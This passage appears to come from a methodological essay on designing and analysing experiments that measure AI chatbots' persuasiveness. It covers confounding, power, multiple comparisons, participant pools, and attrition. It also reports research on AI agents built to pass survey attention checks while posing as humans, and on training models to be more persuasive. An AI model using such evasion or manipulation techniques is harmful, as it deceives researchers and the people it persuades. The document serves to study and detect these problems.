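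The bias can also go the other way. If the AI responds to every objection with more evidence, the most resistant people will receive the most evidence, and evidence will seem to make people less persuadable.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten persuasion strategies. For each extra point on suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, people's opinions moved 0.379 points further toward the chatbot's side on a five-point scale. For each extra point on challenging the person's position, opinions moved 0.334 points less. Citing sources and numbers made almost no difference (0.007 points).

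These results could arise because a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once someone agrees with it, and more likely to challenge someone who disagrees. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the results as associations. The figures barely changed when they compared only people who had talked with the same model under the same instructions, which rules out differences between models as the explanation. Differences between the people could still explain the results, because the researchers didn't randomize which strategies the AI used within a condition.

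The same caution applies to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), in which AI and human advisors argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. Flattery was the strategy most associated with success, but advisors may have found it easier to flatter people who were already starting to agree with them.

### Variables measured after the treatment

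A post-treatment variable is anything researchers measure after random assignment that the treatment could have affected. Everything in a transcript is post-treatment, including its length, tone and the number of questions the participant asked. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) lists three common mistakes: adjusting for such a variable in a statistical model, dropping participants because of it, and analyzing only a subgroup that it defines.

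In this invented example, a chatbot has no effect. Half of the 2,000 participants are interested in politics and rate the policy 60, while the other half are not and rate it 40. Everyone gives a final rating, but the researcher analyzes only "engaged" participants, who wrote at least five messages. Everyone in a neutral chat about dogs writes that many, but most of the uninterested people in the political chat quit before then.

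| | Persuasive chat | Neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Interested people who wrote five messages | 500 | 500 |
| Uninterested people who wrote five messages | 100 | 500 |
| Average rating among those analyzed | 56.7 | 50 |

The study would report an effect of 6.7 points when the true effect is zero. Keeping everyone in the analysis would give the right answer, since both groups of 1,000 average 50.

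Coppock (2019) discusses a study in which researchers emailed election officials a question about voting. The officials answered 70.5% of the emails from senders with non-Latino White names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. That comparison is sound, but the researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, which they could do only for officials who had replied. Some officials may reply only to White senders, so the two sets of replies may come from different kinds of officials. A difference in friendliness could then reflect who replied rather than how they treated the sender.

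### Randomizing the feature itself

The most direct remedy is to randomize something closer to the feature of interest. The AI's opening message is the easiest to randomize, because the participant hasn't yet said anything that could influence it. Researchers can also randomize later messages, for instance by having software choose at random whether the AI's third reply uses a statistic or a story, so that nothing earlier in the conversation affects which version a person gets. However, the result applies only to that point in the conversation, and Fresh and Shin note that the same words can mean different things in different conversations. "I understand your concern" may sound sincere after a friendly exchange and patronizing after a hostile one.

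Researchers can also restrict the AI to a fixed set of messages. The same exchanges then recur often enough to compare, but the AI can no longer respond freely to what people say, which may be the reason for studying a conversation.

Researchers can also randomize the instructions and compare averages across them, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their eight strategies. Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 percentage points on the 0–100 scale per claim. Curious participants can't explain this, because chance decided which strategy each person got. The calculation resembles what economists call an instrumental variable:

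Effect per claim = difference in opinion between instructions / difference in number of claims

This gives the causal effect of a claim only if the instructions affect opinions solely by changing the number of claims. An instruction to tell stories changes much more than that, so the 0.30 figure may include the effects of other differences between the strategies.

### Changing one feature of a text

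With written messages, researchers can have a language model rewrite a text to change one feature. *RATE* (2024) uses this method to study how such features affect the scores that an automated system gives to AI replies. A model might rewrite a negative review to be positive and then back to negative. If the scores after the second rewrite differ from the original ones, the rewriting changed something besides the sentiment. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) recommends other checks on rewrites, such as having people review them.

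A statistical alternative is to randomize many different texts and measure their features. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains a condition from the work of the political scientists Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer. Researchers can isolate the effects of the features they measure only if these features are uncorrelated with everything else in the texts that affects readers. Otherwise, in the simplest case,

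Apparent effect = β + γδ

where β is the effect of the feature, γ is the effect of one unit of another feature that researchers didn't measure, and δ is how much more of it the texts with the first feature contain. If adding statistics persuades people by 1 point, but messages with statistics are also 100 words longer and those words add 2 points, the apparent effect of statistics is 3 points. Measuring length would solve this particular problem. In a live conversation the condition is even harder to meet, since the features also depend on the participant.

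### Slowing the AI down to human speed

The expert-persuader study made the clearest attempt to control a live conversation. To test whether the AI beat the debaters because it wrote so much so quickly, the researchers added a constrained AI with a target average of 51 words per reply and a delay of about 92 seconds before each one. With these constraints, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

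Controlling the length was harder than it sounds. The models followed word limits only loosely, with some regularly writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

New target = (51 − p × average so far) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5 = 42 words. The final average was 55 words, close to the debaters' averages of 54 before coaching and 59 after.

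The AI's lead depended on the length and speed of its replies together, but the researchers changed both at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Shorter replies left room for fewer arguments, but the delays also added about 10 minutes of waiting to a typical conversation, during which people could think of objections or lose interest. The constrained AI also seemed 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, and people may argue back more when they think they are talking with a person. Testing a fast AI with short replies and a slow one with long replies would separate the two effects.

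Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage. The constraint cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. It also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points each, nearly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion.

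The constrained AI's tie with the debaters fits this explanation less well. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims and was no more persuasive. The number of claims probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation unless the debaters' claims were more persuasive than the AI's.

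### Conflicting results on information prompts

Chen and colleagues used exactly the same information instruction as the *Levers* study but found no overall benefit. These are their results by model, averaged across issues, in percentage points.

| Experiment and model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
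| August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| August 2025: Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| August 2025: GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| November 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| November 2025: Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| November 2025: Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| November 2025: GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

The researchers conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT, but the evidence for the harm to GPT is stronger. The differences in August have standard errors of roughly 1.6 points, so the gains could easily be due to chance, while the loss for GPT-4.1 is nearly three times its standard error. The loss for GPT-5 is twice as large again.

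But in the *Levers* study, the instruction made two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, more persuasive, and it helped them more than it helped an older GPT-4o. The studies also differed in country, issues and outcome measure, so the models may not be the only reason the results conflict.

The plain instruction may be part of the explanation, because it lets each model argue in its own way and so is a different treatment for every model. GPT-5 with the plain instruction suggested concrete actions unusually often and was the most persuasive combination in the November experiment. The information instruction may have replaced an approach that already worked well. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign GPT-5 to suggest actions or avoid them, with and without the information instruction.

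### AI as a uniform persuader

Some researchers see AI as a way to make conversations more uniform. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a "very well-trained confederate", meaning someone who works for the researcher and plays a role with participants. They ran two experiments with about 3,700 Americans in total. GPT-4 used one of four approaches: a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn conversation arguing for a position, or a six-turn conversation encouraging people to find their own reasons to change their minds.

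Argyle and colleagues also checked whether the approaches differed in the intended way. They converted the AI's texts into lists of 1,024 numbers that represent their meaning, then plotted them in two dimensions. The full texts formed separate clusters for the four approaches, but one-sentence summaries of the main arguments overlapped. They conclude that the AI made similar arguments in different ways. They see the small differences in the AI's wording from one participant to the next as an advantage, because the results don't depend on one particular message.

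This is a useful check, but a one-sentence summary leaves out how many claims the AI made, how accurate they were and how long the conversation lasted. The approach that encouraged people to find their own reasons also gave them no new information, so it differed from the others in content as well as style.

A human confederate would still be harder to control. People differ in patience and tone, and they can get tired or learn from one conversation to the next. An AI avoids most of this if the developer doesn't update it during the study and it doesn't remember earlier participants. But differences between people may be smaller than researchers expect. In the expert-persuader study, the estimated standard deviation of true persuasiveness among people in the same group was only about 0.7 points, and they showed no sign of getting worse over more conversations. By comparison, the two versions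 of GPT-4o in the *Levers* study differed by 3.5 points.

### What a study has to report

"GPT-4o" is therefore not a sufficient description of a treatment. To let others repeat an experiment or work out why their results differ, a report should include:

- the exact model version, its settings and the dates of the conversations
- the full instructions, including any rules for length or delay
- how often the AI refused to argue for its assigned side, for each model and position
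- the number of turns, the words written by each side and the time the AI took to reply
- the transcripts, or measurements taken from them

Refusals can make a model look less persuasive than it is when it cooperates. If a model moves people by 10 points when it cooperates but refuses in 20% of conversations, and a refusal has no effect, the study will report an effect of 8 points. A model that always cooperates and moves people by 8 points would get the same result. Dropping the refusals isn't safe, because something the participant said may have triggered them, which makes refusal a post-treatment variable. Chen and colleagues found almost no refusals. Their chatbots always cooperated in August, and in November they found a single conversation in which Claude declined to persuade and discussed both sides.

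A model can also agree to argue for a position and do it badly. Jones and colleagues found that some wrong answers were hard for advisors to defend coherently. Readers couldn't detect this from a refusal rate of zero, but they could see it in the transcripts. The researchers released all of them in anonymized form.

For the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations, along with measurements from the rest. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow its researchers to share the remaining conversations, because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive AI. The *Levers* study did such training with 56,283 earlier conversations. It trained a model to pick the most promising of several possible replies, which made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. Withholding transcripts makes this training harder,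 but it also stops other researchers from checking the claim counts against the original conversations.

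## How many participants it takes to compare models

In the invented example, it takes about 100 participants per group to show that a chatbot persuades people. Detecting that one chatbot is slightly more persuasive than another can take thousands, because the effects of two persuasive chatbots differ much less from each other than from the effect of a neutral chat.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a true effect of a given size. Detecting it usually means getting a p-value below 0.05, so that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that one in five such studies will miss the effect. For two groups of equal size,

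Participants per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²(1 − ρ²)/δ²

- δ is the true difference that the researchers want to be able to detect.
- σ is the SD of the ratings, which is 30 in the example.
- ρ is the correlation between the first and second ratings, here 0.8, so 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance that remains after adjusting for the pretest.
- The 2 is there because both groups add noise to the comparison.
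- 1.96 is how many standard errors from zero an estimate must be to count as significant.
- 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the power to 80%. Without it, the study would miss the effect half the time, because estimates fall below the true value as often as above it.

| Difference to detect | People per group with a pretest | Without a pretest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points (chatbot against control) | 104 | 288 |
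| 2 points (one model against another) | 1,270 | 3,530 |
| 1 point (one model against another) | 5,080 | 14,100 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people, because the formula divides by δ².

Studies that are too small also exaggerate the differences they find. If researchers use 104 people per group to compare two models that are really 2 points apart, they have only about a 13% chance of a significant result. To be significant, the difference they estimate would have to be at least 4.9 points, more than twice the true difference.

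The hardest number to choose is δ. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* aimed for 90% power to detect a difference of 0.15 SDs, equivalent to a chatbot losing a quarter of its persuasive effect. The researchers say they have "no scientific justification" for the 0.15. With 1.28 in place of 0.84 for the higher power, the formula gives 467 people per group, close to the 500 they chose after simulating the study.

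### How secure the 2026 ranking is

The March 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models are the most persuasive and Grok the least. These are the effects in the August 2025 experiment, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | College tuition | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
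| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 (1.4) | 15.9 (1.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 (1.3) | 14.1 (1.2) |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (1.3) | 11.7 (1.1) |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 (1.3) | 12.7 (1.1) |

On tuition, the 95% confidence intervals for Claude (19.8 to 25.1) and Grok (16.2 to 21.4) overlap, but this doesn't rule out a significant difference between the models. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, while a difference between independent estimates is already significant at 2.8.

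These estimates aren't independent either, because both use the same placebo group. If that group happened to be unusually favorable to the tuition policy, both models would look less persuasive by the same amount and the gap between them wouldn't change:

(Claude − placebo) − (Grok − placebo) = Claude − Grok

If the two estimates were independent, the 3.6-point gap would have a standard error of √(1.4² + 1.3²) = 1.9 and a p-value of about 0.06. But both estimates use the same placebo group, so that group's sampling error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. About 1,000 people talked with each model on each issue, and the placebo group had about 2,000. If answers vary equally in every group, the placebo group accounts for a third of each squared standard error. Removing that third lowers the gap's standard error to about 1.6 and the p-value to about 0.02.

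Hackenburg and colleagues tested such a difference in *Levers*. The intervals for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (11.0 to 12.6 points) and GPT-4.5 (9.7 to 11.4) overlapped when each model was compared with the control group. When the researchers compared the two models directly, without the control group, GPT-4o was 1.26 points more persuasive, with a standard error of 0.44 (p = 0.004). Treating the two estimates against the control group as independent would have given a standard error of 0.61.

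Claude's lead over Grok in the benchmark is fairly secure. In August it averaged 3.4 percentage points across the two issues, with a standard error of about 1.0. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Grok 4 in all four combinations of issue and stance, by between 2.2 and 12.3 points. The intervals for their overall effects still overlap widely (8.7 to 28.6 and 5.9 to 17.8), mainly because some combinations were much easier to argue than others. Those differences in difficulty affect both models, so the overlap is only weak evidence against a gap between them.

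The rest of the order is much less certain. For the average of the two August issues, the smallest difference the study had an 80% chance of detecting was about 2.9 points (2.8 times the standard error of the difference). Claude Sonnet 4 led Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 1.7 points, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 swapped places between the issues.

Claude's first place in November depends on how researchers measure persuasiveness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 3.1 points overall, mostly because it did very well arguing for in-state tuition. On the full five-point scale the two were almost level, at 0.576 and 0.563, and GPT-5 did better with the plain instruction.

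The seven models also weren't all tested in the same experiment. Only Grok 4 was in both the August and November experiments, and when arguing against a higher minimum wage it had an effect of 12.7 points in August and 10.2 in November. The November figure comes only from people who had supported the increase, which could explain the gap, but so could chance. Either way, a difference of 2 or 3 points between an August model and its successor isn't evidence that the newer one is more or less persuasive.

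Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the ranking only describes late 2025. Linch (2026) says in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI systems are today, or were even three months ago.

### When conversations are not independent

The sample-size formula assumes that every observation comes from a different person. Suppose 1,000 people each have four conversations in the same condition, and the results of any two conversations by one person have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be with 4,000 different people, by a factor of

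1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9

The 4,000 conversations provide only as much information as about 2,100 independent ones, so a standard error of 1.0 calculated as if they were all independent should be nearly 1.4.

Answers from the same person tend to be related, which matters for studies such as the comparison of AI with expert humans by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the average participant had nearly three conversations. Clustered standard errors correct for this by allowing one person's answers to be related, and a multilevel model does so by estimating how much people differ from one another. The problem is smaller if the software picks a new condition for each conversation, because an easily persuaded person then adds to the results of several conditions instead of just one.

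Using only a few human persuaders, like using only a few issues, adds uncertainty that recruiting more participants can't reduce. If 19 canvassers hold thousands of conversations, the size of this uncertainty is τ/√19, where τ is the SD of true persuasiveness among canvassers. With the expert study's estimate of 0.7 points for τ, that is only 0.16 points, so ignoring it would have done little harm. If τ were 4 points, it would be 0.9 points.

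For designs like these, simulating the study is often easier than finding the right formula. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes 1,000 simulated runs of an experiment in which AI persuaders increased compliance by 10% and human persuaders by 5%. The researchers counted how often their planned analysis detected the difference, and found that asking each participant ten questions was an efficient use of resources. The simulation relied on a pilot study of 35 people, which they acknowledge was too small to give reliable figures for individual questions.

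### Many comparisons and the best prompt

If researchers run 20 independent tests and none of the effects is real, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Comparing seven models with one another takes 21 tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/21 ≈ 0.0024. Holm's version is less strict. It applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value, then 0.05/20 to the next smallest and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

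With the Bonferroni threshold, detecting a 2-point difference between any given pair of models in the invented example takes about 2,440 people per model instead of 1,270. The total for all seven models is roughly 17,000. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 language models as substitutes for survey respondents, had 666 pairs to compare. With a sample of 100, correcting for all 666 comparisons raised the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 SDs. The researchers would have needed a sample nearly three times as large to offset this.

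Testing many prompts and reporting the best one causes a similar problem. The best prompt is usually good but also lucky, so its result overstates how well it will do next time. In the first set of conversations in the *Levers* study, a strategy based on parliamentary debates did best of the eight, beating the basic instruction by 1.97 points, compared with 1.41 for the information strategy. In the next three sets, the debate strategy's advantage was 1.11, 0.72 and 1.16 points, and the information strategy did best each time. The issues and some of the models also changed after the first set, so luck may not be the only reason for the drop.

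One remedy is to pick the winner with one part of the data and measure its effect with another. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of this called cross-fitting to estimate how persuasive an AI would be with the best combination of model, training, instructions and personalization. They trained a statistical model on some conversations to predict the effect of each combination, then used it to find the 500 other conversations that should be most persuasive. The actual effect in those 500 was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4.

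Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves every estimate toward the average:

Adjusted estimate = average + (estimate − average) × τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the SD of true persuasiveness among the models, and SE leaves out the noise from the shared control group. For the August results on tuition, τ is about 1.3 and SE about 1.1, so each model's estimated distance from the average shrinks to about 60% of the measured distance. Claude's lead over Grok falls from 3.6 points to about 2.2. With only four models, τ is a rough guess, but 2.2 probably predicts the gap in a repeat of the experiment better than 3.6 does.

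These corrections work only if readers know how many analyses the researchers tried. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before collecting the data, so that readers can see any later changes. Chen and colleagues had planned to combine their November results with a method that assumes each model has the same effect on every issue. They used a random-effects analysis instead, which was sensible given how much the effects varied. They reported the change and said their results were robust to it.

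### When "not significant" doesn't mean "equal"

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant differences between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models and suggested that no model is consistently more persuasive than the others. But it had only three to five results for each family, and it warns that its subgroups may have been too small to reveal meaningful differences. It estimated the difference between Claude 3 and GPT-4 models at −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.10. Meta-analyses usually express such figures in SDs. If this one does, the interval includes a difference of 0.30 SDs, which in the invented example would be 9 points, more than the chatbot's whole effect.

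The *Levers* study has a similar result. Across all its models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasiveness. Among models whose developers had done the later stages of training themselves, the estimate was 0.32 points and not significant. The interval ran from −1.18 to 1.85, so the data are compatible both with no gain from scale and with a gain as large as the one across all models.

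To show that two models are about equally persuasive, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest difference they would ignore, such as 2 points. They then conclude that the models are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2. In the invented example, this takes about 1,390 people per group for 80% power, even if the models are exactly equal. Detecting a 2-point difference takes slightly fewer.

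*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which studied whether emotional stories sway decisions made by language models, shows how much sample size matters. With 20 decisions per condition, the study could reliably detect only a difference in approval rates of about 44 percentage points or more, so finding no difference would have been very weak evidence that the stories had no effect. Across all 14,618 decisions, the observed difference was 0.3 points, and the sample was large enough to reasonably test whether the true difference was within 3 points of zero.

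The tie between the coached debaters and the AI slowed to human speed is also fairly convincing, because its confidence interval excludes a 2-point advantage for either side, though not a 1-point difference.

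## Recruiting participants online and generalizing to a population

Participants in the *Levers* study, the petition experiments and the comparison with expert persuaders all came from Prolific, where people choose paid studies from a list. In the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour to the participants they were trying to persuade. Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is an older marketplace of the same kind, and CloudResearch Connect is a newer one. Lucid, now part of the company Cint, gathers respondents from many survey companies.

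People volunteer for all of these pools. A probability panel such as AmeriSpeak instead picks households at random and invites the people who live there. This costs more, and many people decline, but nobody can join by looking for paid surveys. Members of probability panels also tend to take fewer surveys than members of opt-in panels, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*.

Some Prolific users have a great deal of practice at taking part in studies. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Over about three years, these people completed 712,930 studies, or roughly 1,750 each. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific users, about 63% said they used ChatGPT every week, so most of them are used to chatting with an AI.

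Prolific's participant pool is also small compared with the studies that draw on it. In the summer of 2026, it had about 102,000 active users in the US and 53,500 in the UK. The *Levers* study and the petition experiments together collected about 95,000 responses from British adults, so some people have probably talked with a persuasive AI in several studies. Many talked with one several times within the expert-persuader study, although the AI's advantage over humans also appeared in people's first sessions.

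### When an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong answer

A study can correctly estimate how persuasive a chatbot is even if its participants' opinions differ from the public's. Suppose participants rate a policy 60 on average and the public rates it 50. The study would overestimate the public's rating by 10 points, but if the chatbot would move everyone by 7 points, the study would still correctly estimate an effect of 7 points. The estimate would be wrong for the public only if the chatbot affects people missing from the sample differently.

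In this invented example, the chatbot is more persuasive to people who already use chatbots regularly, and such people are twice as common in the sample as in the public.

| | Persuasive effect | Share of the sample | Share of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular chatbot users | 9 points | 60% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 4 points | 40% | 70% |

Suppose the effect is 9 points in one group and 4 points in another, and the first group makes up 60% of a study's participants but only 30% of the public. The study's average effect would be 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7 points, while the average effect on the public would be 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5 points. If the effect were the same in both groups, the mix wouldn't matter.

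Reweighting, as in the earlier comparison with a minimum wage advertisement, can correct the estimate. A weight of 0.5 for regular users and 1.75 for everyone else brings the average to 5.5 points. The price is a loss of precision, because the result now depends heavily on fewer people. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

With 2,000 participants, this comes to about 1,450, and the standard error rises from 0.80 to 0.94 points.

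The correction works only if researchers weight on the characteristic that makes the effects differ. If they weight by age instead, and 60% of the participants in every age group are regular chatbot users, the weighted sample will match the public's ages but the estimate will still be 7 points. A sample described as "representative" usually matches the public on characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, which may have little to do with how people respond to an AI. Weighting also can't correct for the absence of people who would never join a survey panel, if they respond differently from everyone who does.

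### Evidence from other survey experiments

Results from ordinary survey experiments on unrepresentative samples have generalized better than many researchers feared. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, compared 20 experiments on MTurk with the same experiments on a sample designed to represent the US population, and found that many of the effects were similar.

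Results from online panels could generalize to a population because effects vary little between people, or because they vary in ways unrelated to who joins a panel. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, looked at subgroups in 27 pairs of original studies and replications. With some exceptions, effects were similar across the subgroups, which supports the first explanation.

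We have good reason to be less confident that results will generalize when participants have long conversations with an AI. The earlier experiments mostly used short texts or changes of wording, so everyone in a condition read the same text. In a chat, participants partly decide how much persuasion they get. Someone who asks questions for ten turns reads far more arguments than someone who sends two short replies and leaves.

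Chen and colleagues compared transcripts from Prolific with transcripts from people they had recruited through ads on Meta's platforms, and found that the Prolific users were more willing to engage. In their first survey experiment, the median participant wrote about 98 words. Among the people recruited through Meta for a $1 payment, 59% wrote nothing, so they saw only the chatbot's opening line. If the other 41% had moved by 7 points and those who wrote nothing hadn't moved, the average effect would have been 2.9 points.

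The transcripts don't show whether Meta users who did talk were harder to persuade. In the expert-persuader study, the AI had a significant advantage over humans in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined, which is some reassurance that the result holds across different kinds of people. But everyone in those subgroups had chosen to take part in a paid study, and the researchers acknowledge that people who wouldn't opt into such conversations may respond differently. A better test would run the same conversation on Prolific and on a probability panel, and compare both how much people write and how much they are persuaded.

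### Attention checks

An attention check is a question that people can easily answer correctly if they read it, such as one that tells them to choose "strongly disagree". It catches people who click through without reading, people who don't understand the language, and simple bots. Respondents who look like bots are often human. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation in which Leib Litman found that people in other countries who knew little English were answering surveys for the money.

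Careless participants make a treatment look weaker. If 10% of people in the invented experiment clicked at random, an effect of 7 points would shrink to 6.3. Removing careless participants gives a better estimate of the chatbot's effect on people who pay attention, but it also makes the sample less like the public, which includes many inattentive people.

Attention checks should come before random assignment, so that chance decides which attentive people go into which group. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), which compared messages written by language models of different sizes, put its check immediately before assignment. An attention check after a long conversation is a post-treatment variable, because the conversation may affect who passes. A heated argument about immigration, for example, may tire people more than a chat about dogs.

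Exclusions based on the conversation itself have the same problem. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, removed 24 people, about 4% of those who had finished, because they failed a second attention check, gave the AI no response or had a very short, incoherent conversation. In the first experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the researchers excluded 73 of the 8,412 people they had randomized for failing an attention check. Such a small number could hardly have changed the result, wherever in the survey the check appeared.

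### Answers written by AI

Passing attention checks no longer proves that a participant is human. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes surveys while playing a person with a given age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also pretended not to know things that few people know, and it usually guessed the purpose of the two political science experiments he gave it. An agent like this could produce the result a researcher hopes for without being persuaded.

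Evidence that an agent can complete a survey doesn't establish that many do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood conflated people who get help from a chatbot, agents that someone sends to a single survey, and agents that maintain a panel account without human involvement. The last kind would have to pass the platform's identity checks and build a credible history. One author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful because different evidence is relevant to each case.

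The best evidence on AI agents answering surveys comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, so they knew these respondents were human. Five tests worked well. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of these five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 11.8% on Cint's platform and 41.0% on MTurk. The Prolific figure represents 12 of 200 people and isn't significantly different from the figure for verified humans. Some respondents who failed were probably people pasting text rather than agents.

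A study funded by Prolific reached a similar conclusion. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't let them use its detection tool. The study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't depend on that tool and also found by far the most failures on MTurk.

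Participants who ask a chatbot for help are harder to count. Sehgal and colleagues compared 408 Prolific users' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their submissions, and 5% of the users made 64% of these assisted submissions. More than half of the assisted submissions included help with attitudes, preferences or other personal answers. Researchers using Prolific paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions.

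Other estimates are much higher. Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people for *A Penny for Your Prompts* and found that the share giving AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though copying doesn't prove they used AI. These studies looked at particular tasks, while the 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies, many of which needed little writing. A persuasive chat is mostly writing, so its rate could well be above 1%. The ChatGPT histories also leave out help from other AI services, which most of the 408 users had.

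### When the treatment is itself a chat

If a participant pastes the persuader's argument into ChatGPT and sends back its answer, the conversation is between two AI systems, and the person may not have read either side. This can bias the measured persuasive effect in either direction. If 5% of participants are AI agents whose ratings never change, a 7-point effect on humans is measured as 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 points. If the agents instead agree with the persuader and raise their ratings by 40 points, the measured effect is 6.65 + 0.05 × 40 = 8.65 points. Sehgal and colleagues cite simulations of other kinds of studies in which the bias also went in both directions. In one, AI help with 10% of answers reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 SDs, and in another, help with 4.4% raised an effect by 2.3 percentage points.

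Participants in the treatment group may also be more likely to get help from an AI than those in the control group, since they have to defend their views for ten minutes instead of watching a 30-second video. An active control reduces this difference because both groups have to type.

Researchers can block pasting, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the expert-persuader study, but people can still retype an answer. Recording how people type seems to work better. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, checks for unusual typing speed, too few keystrokes and suspicious pasting flagged every commercial agent that had only simple instructions, without flagging any verified humans. An agent whose designer knew all the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. The gap between cost and payment will probably narrow as AI gets cheaper.

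As with attention checks, it is safest to exclude people based on what they typed before they were assigned to a condition. The *Levers* study had a suitable place for this, since everyone had to write a few sentences before the main survey.

### People who quit partway through

Differential attrition can be a difference in who drops out as well as in how many. Suppose 10% of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot quit before the final questions, and they would have rated the policy 20 points lower than those who stayed. The average of those who stayed is then 0.10 × 20 = 2 points too high. In the invented example, the treatment group's 58 should have been 56, and the true effect is 5 points instead of 7. More generally,

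Bias in the effect = q₁d₁ − q₀d₀

where q is the share of a group that quit and d is how much higher the stayers' average is than the quitters' would have been. The subscript 1 stands for the treatment group and 0 for the control group. If the control group loses 10% of its members and they are also 20 points below the rest, the two errors cancel out. If it loses 10% at random, the bias is still 2 points, even though the dropout rates are equal.

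A good first check is the dropout rate in each group. In Chen and colleagues' first 2025 experiment, final answers were missing for 0.2% of the placebo group, 0.8% of people whose chatbot said it was an AI and 2.3% of those whose chatbot said it was a human. The last two rates differ noticeably, but both are so small that even if the missing people would have scored a full point lower than the others on the five-point scale, the comparison between the two chatbots would be off by only 0.015 points.

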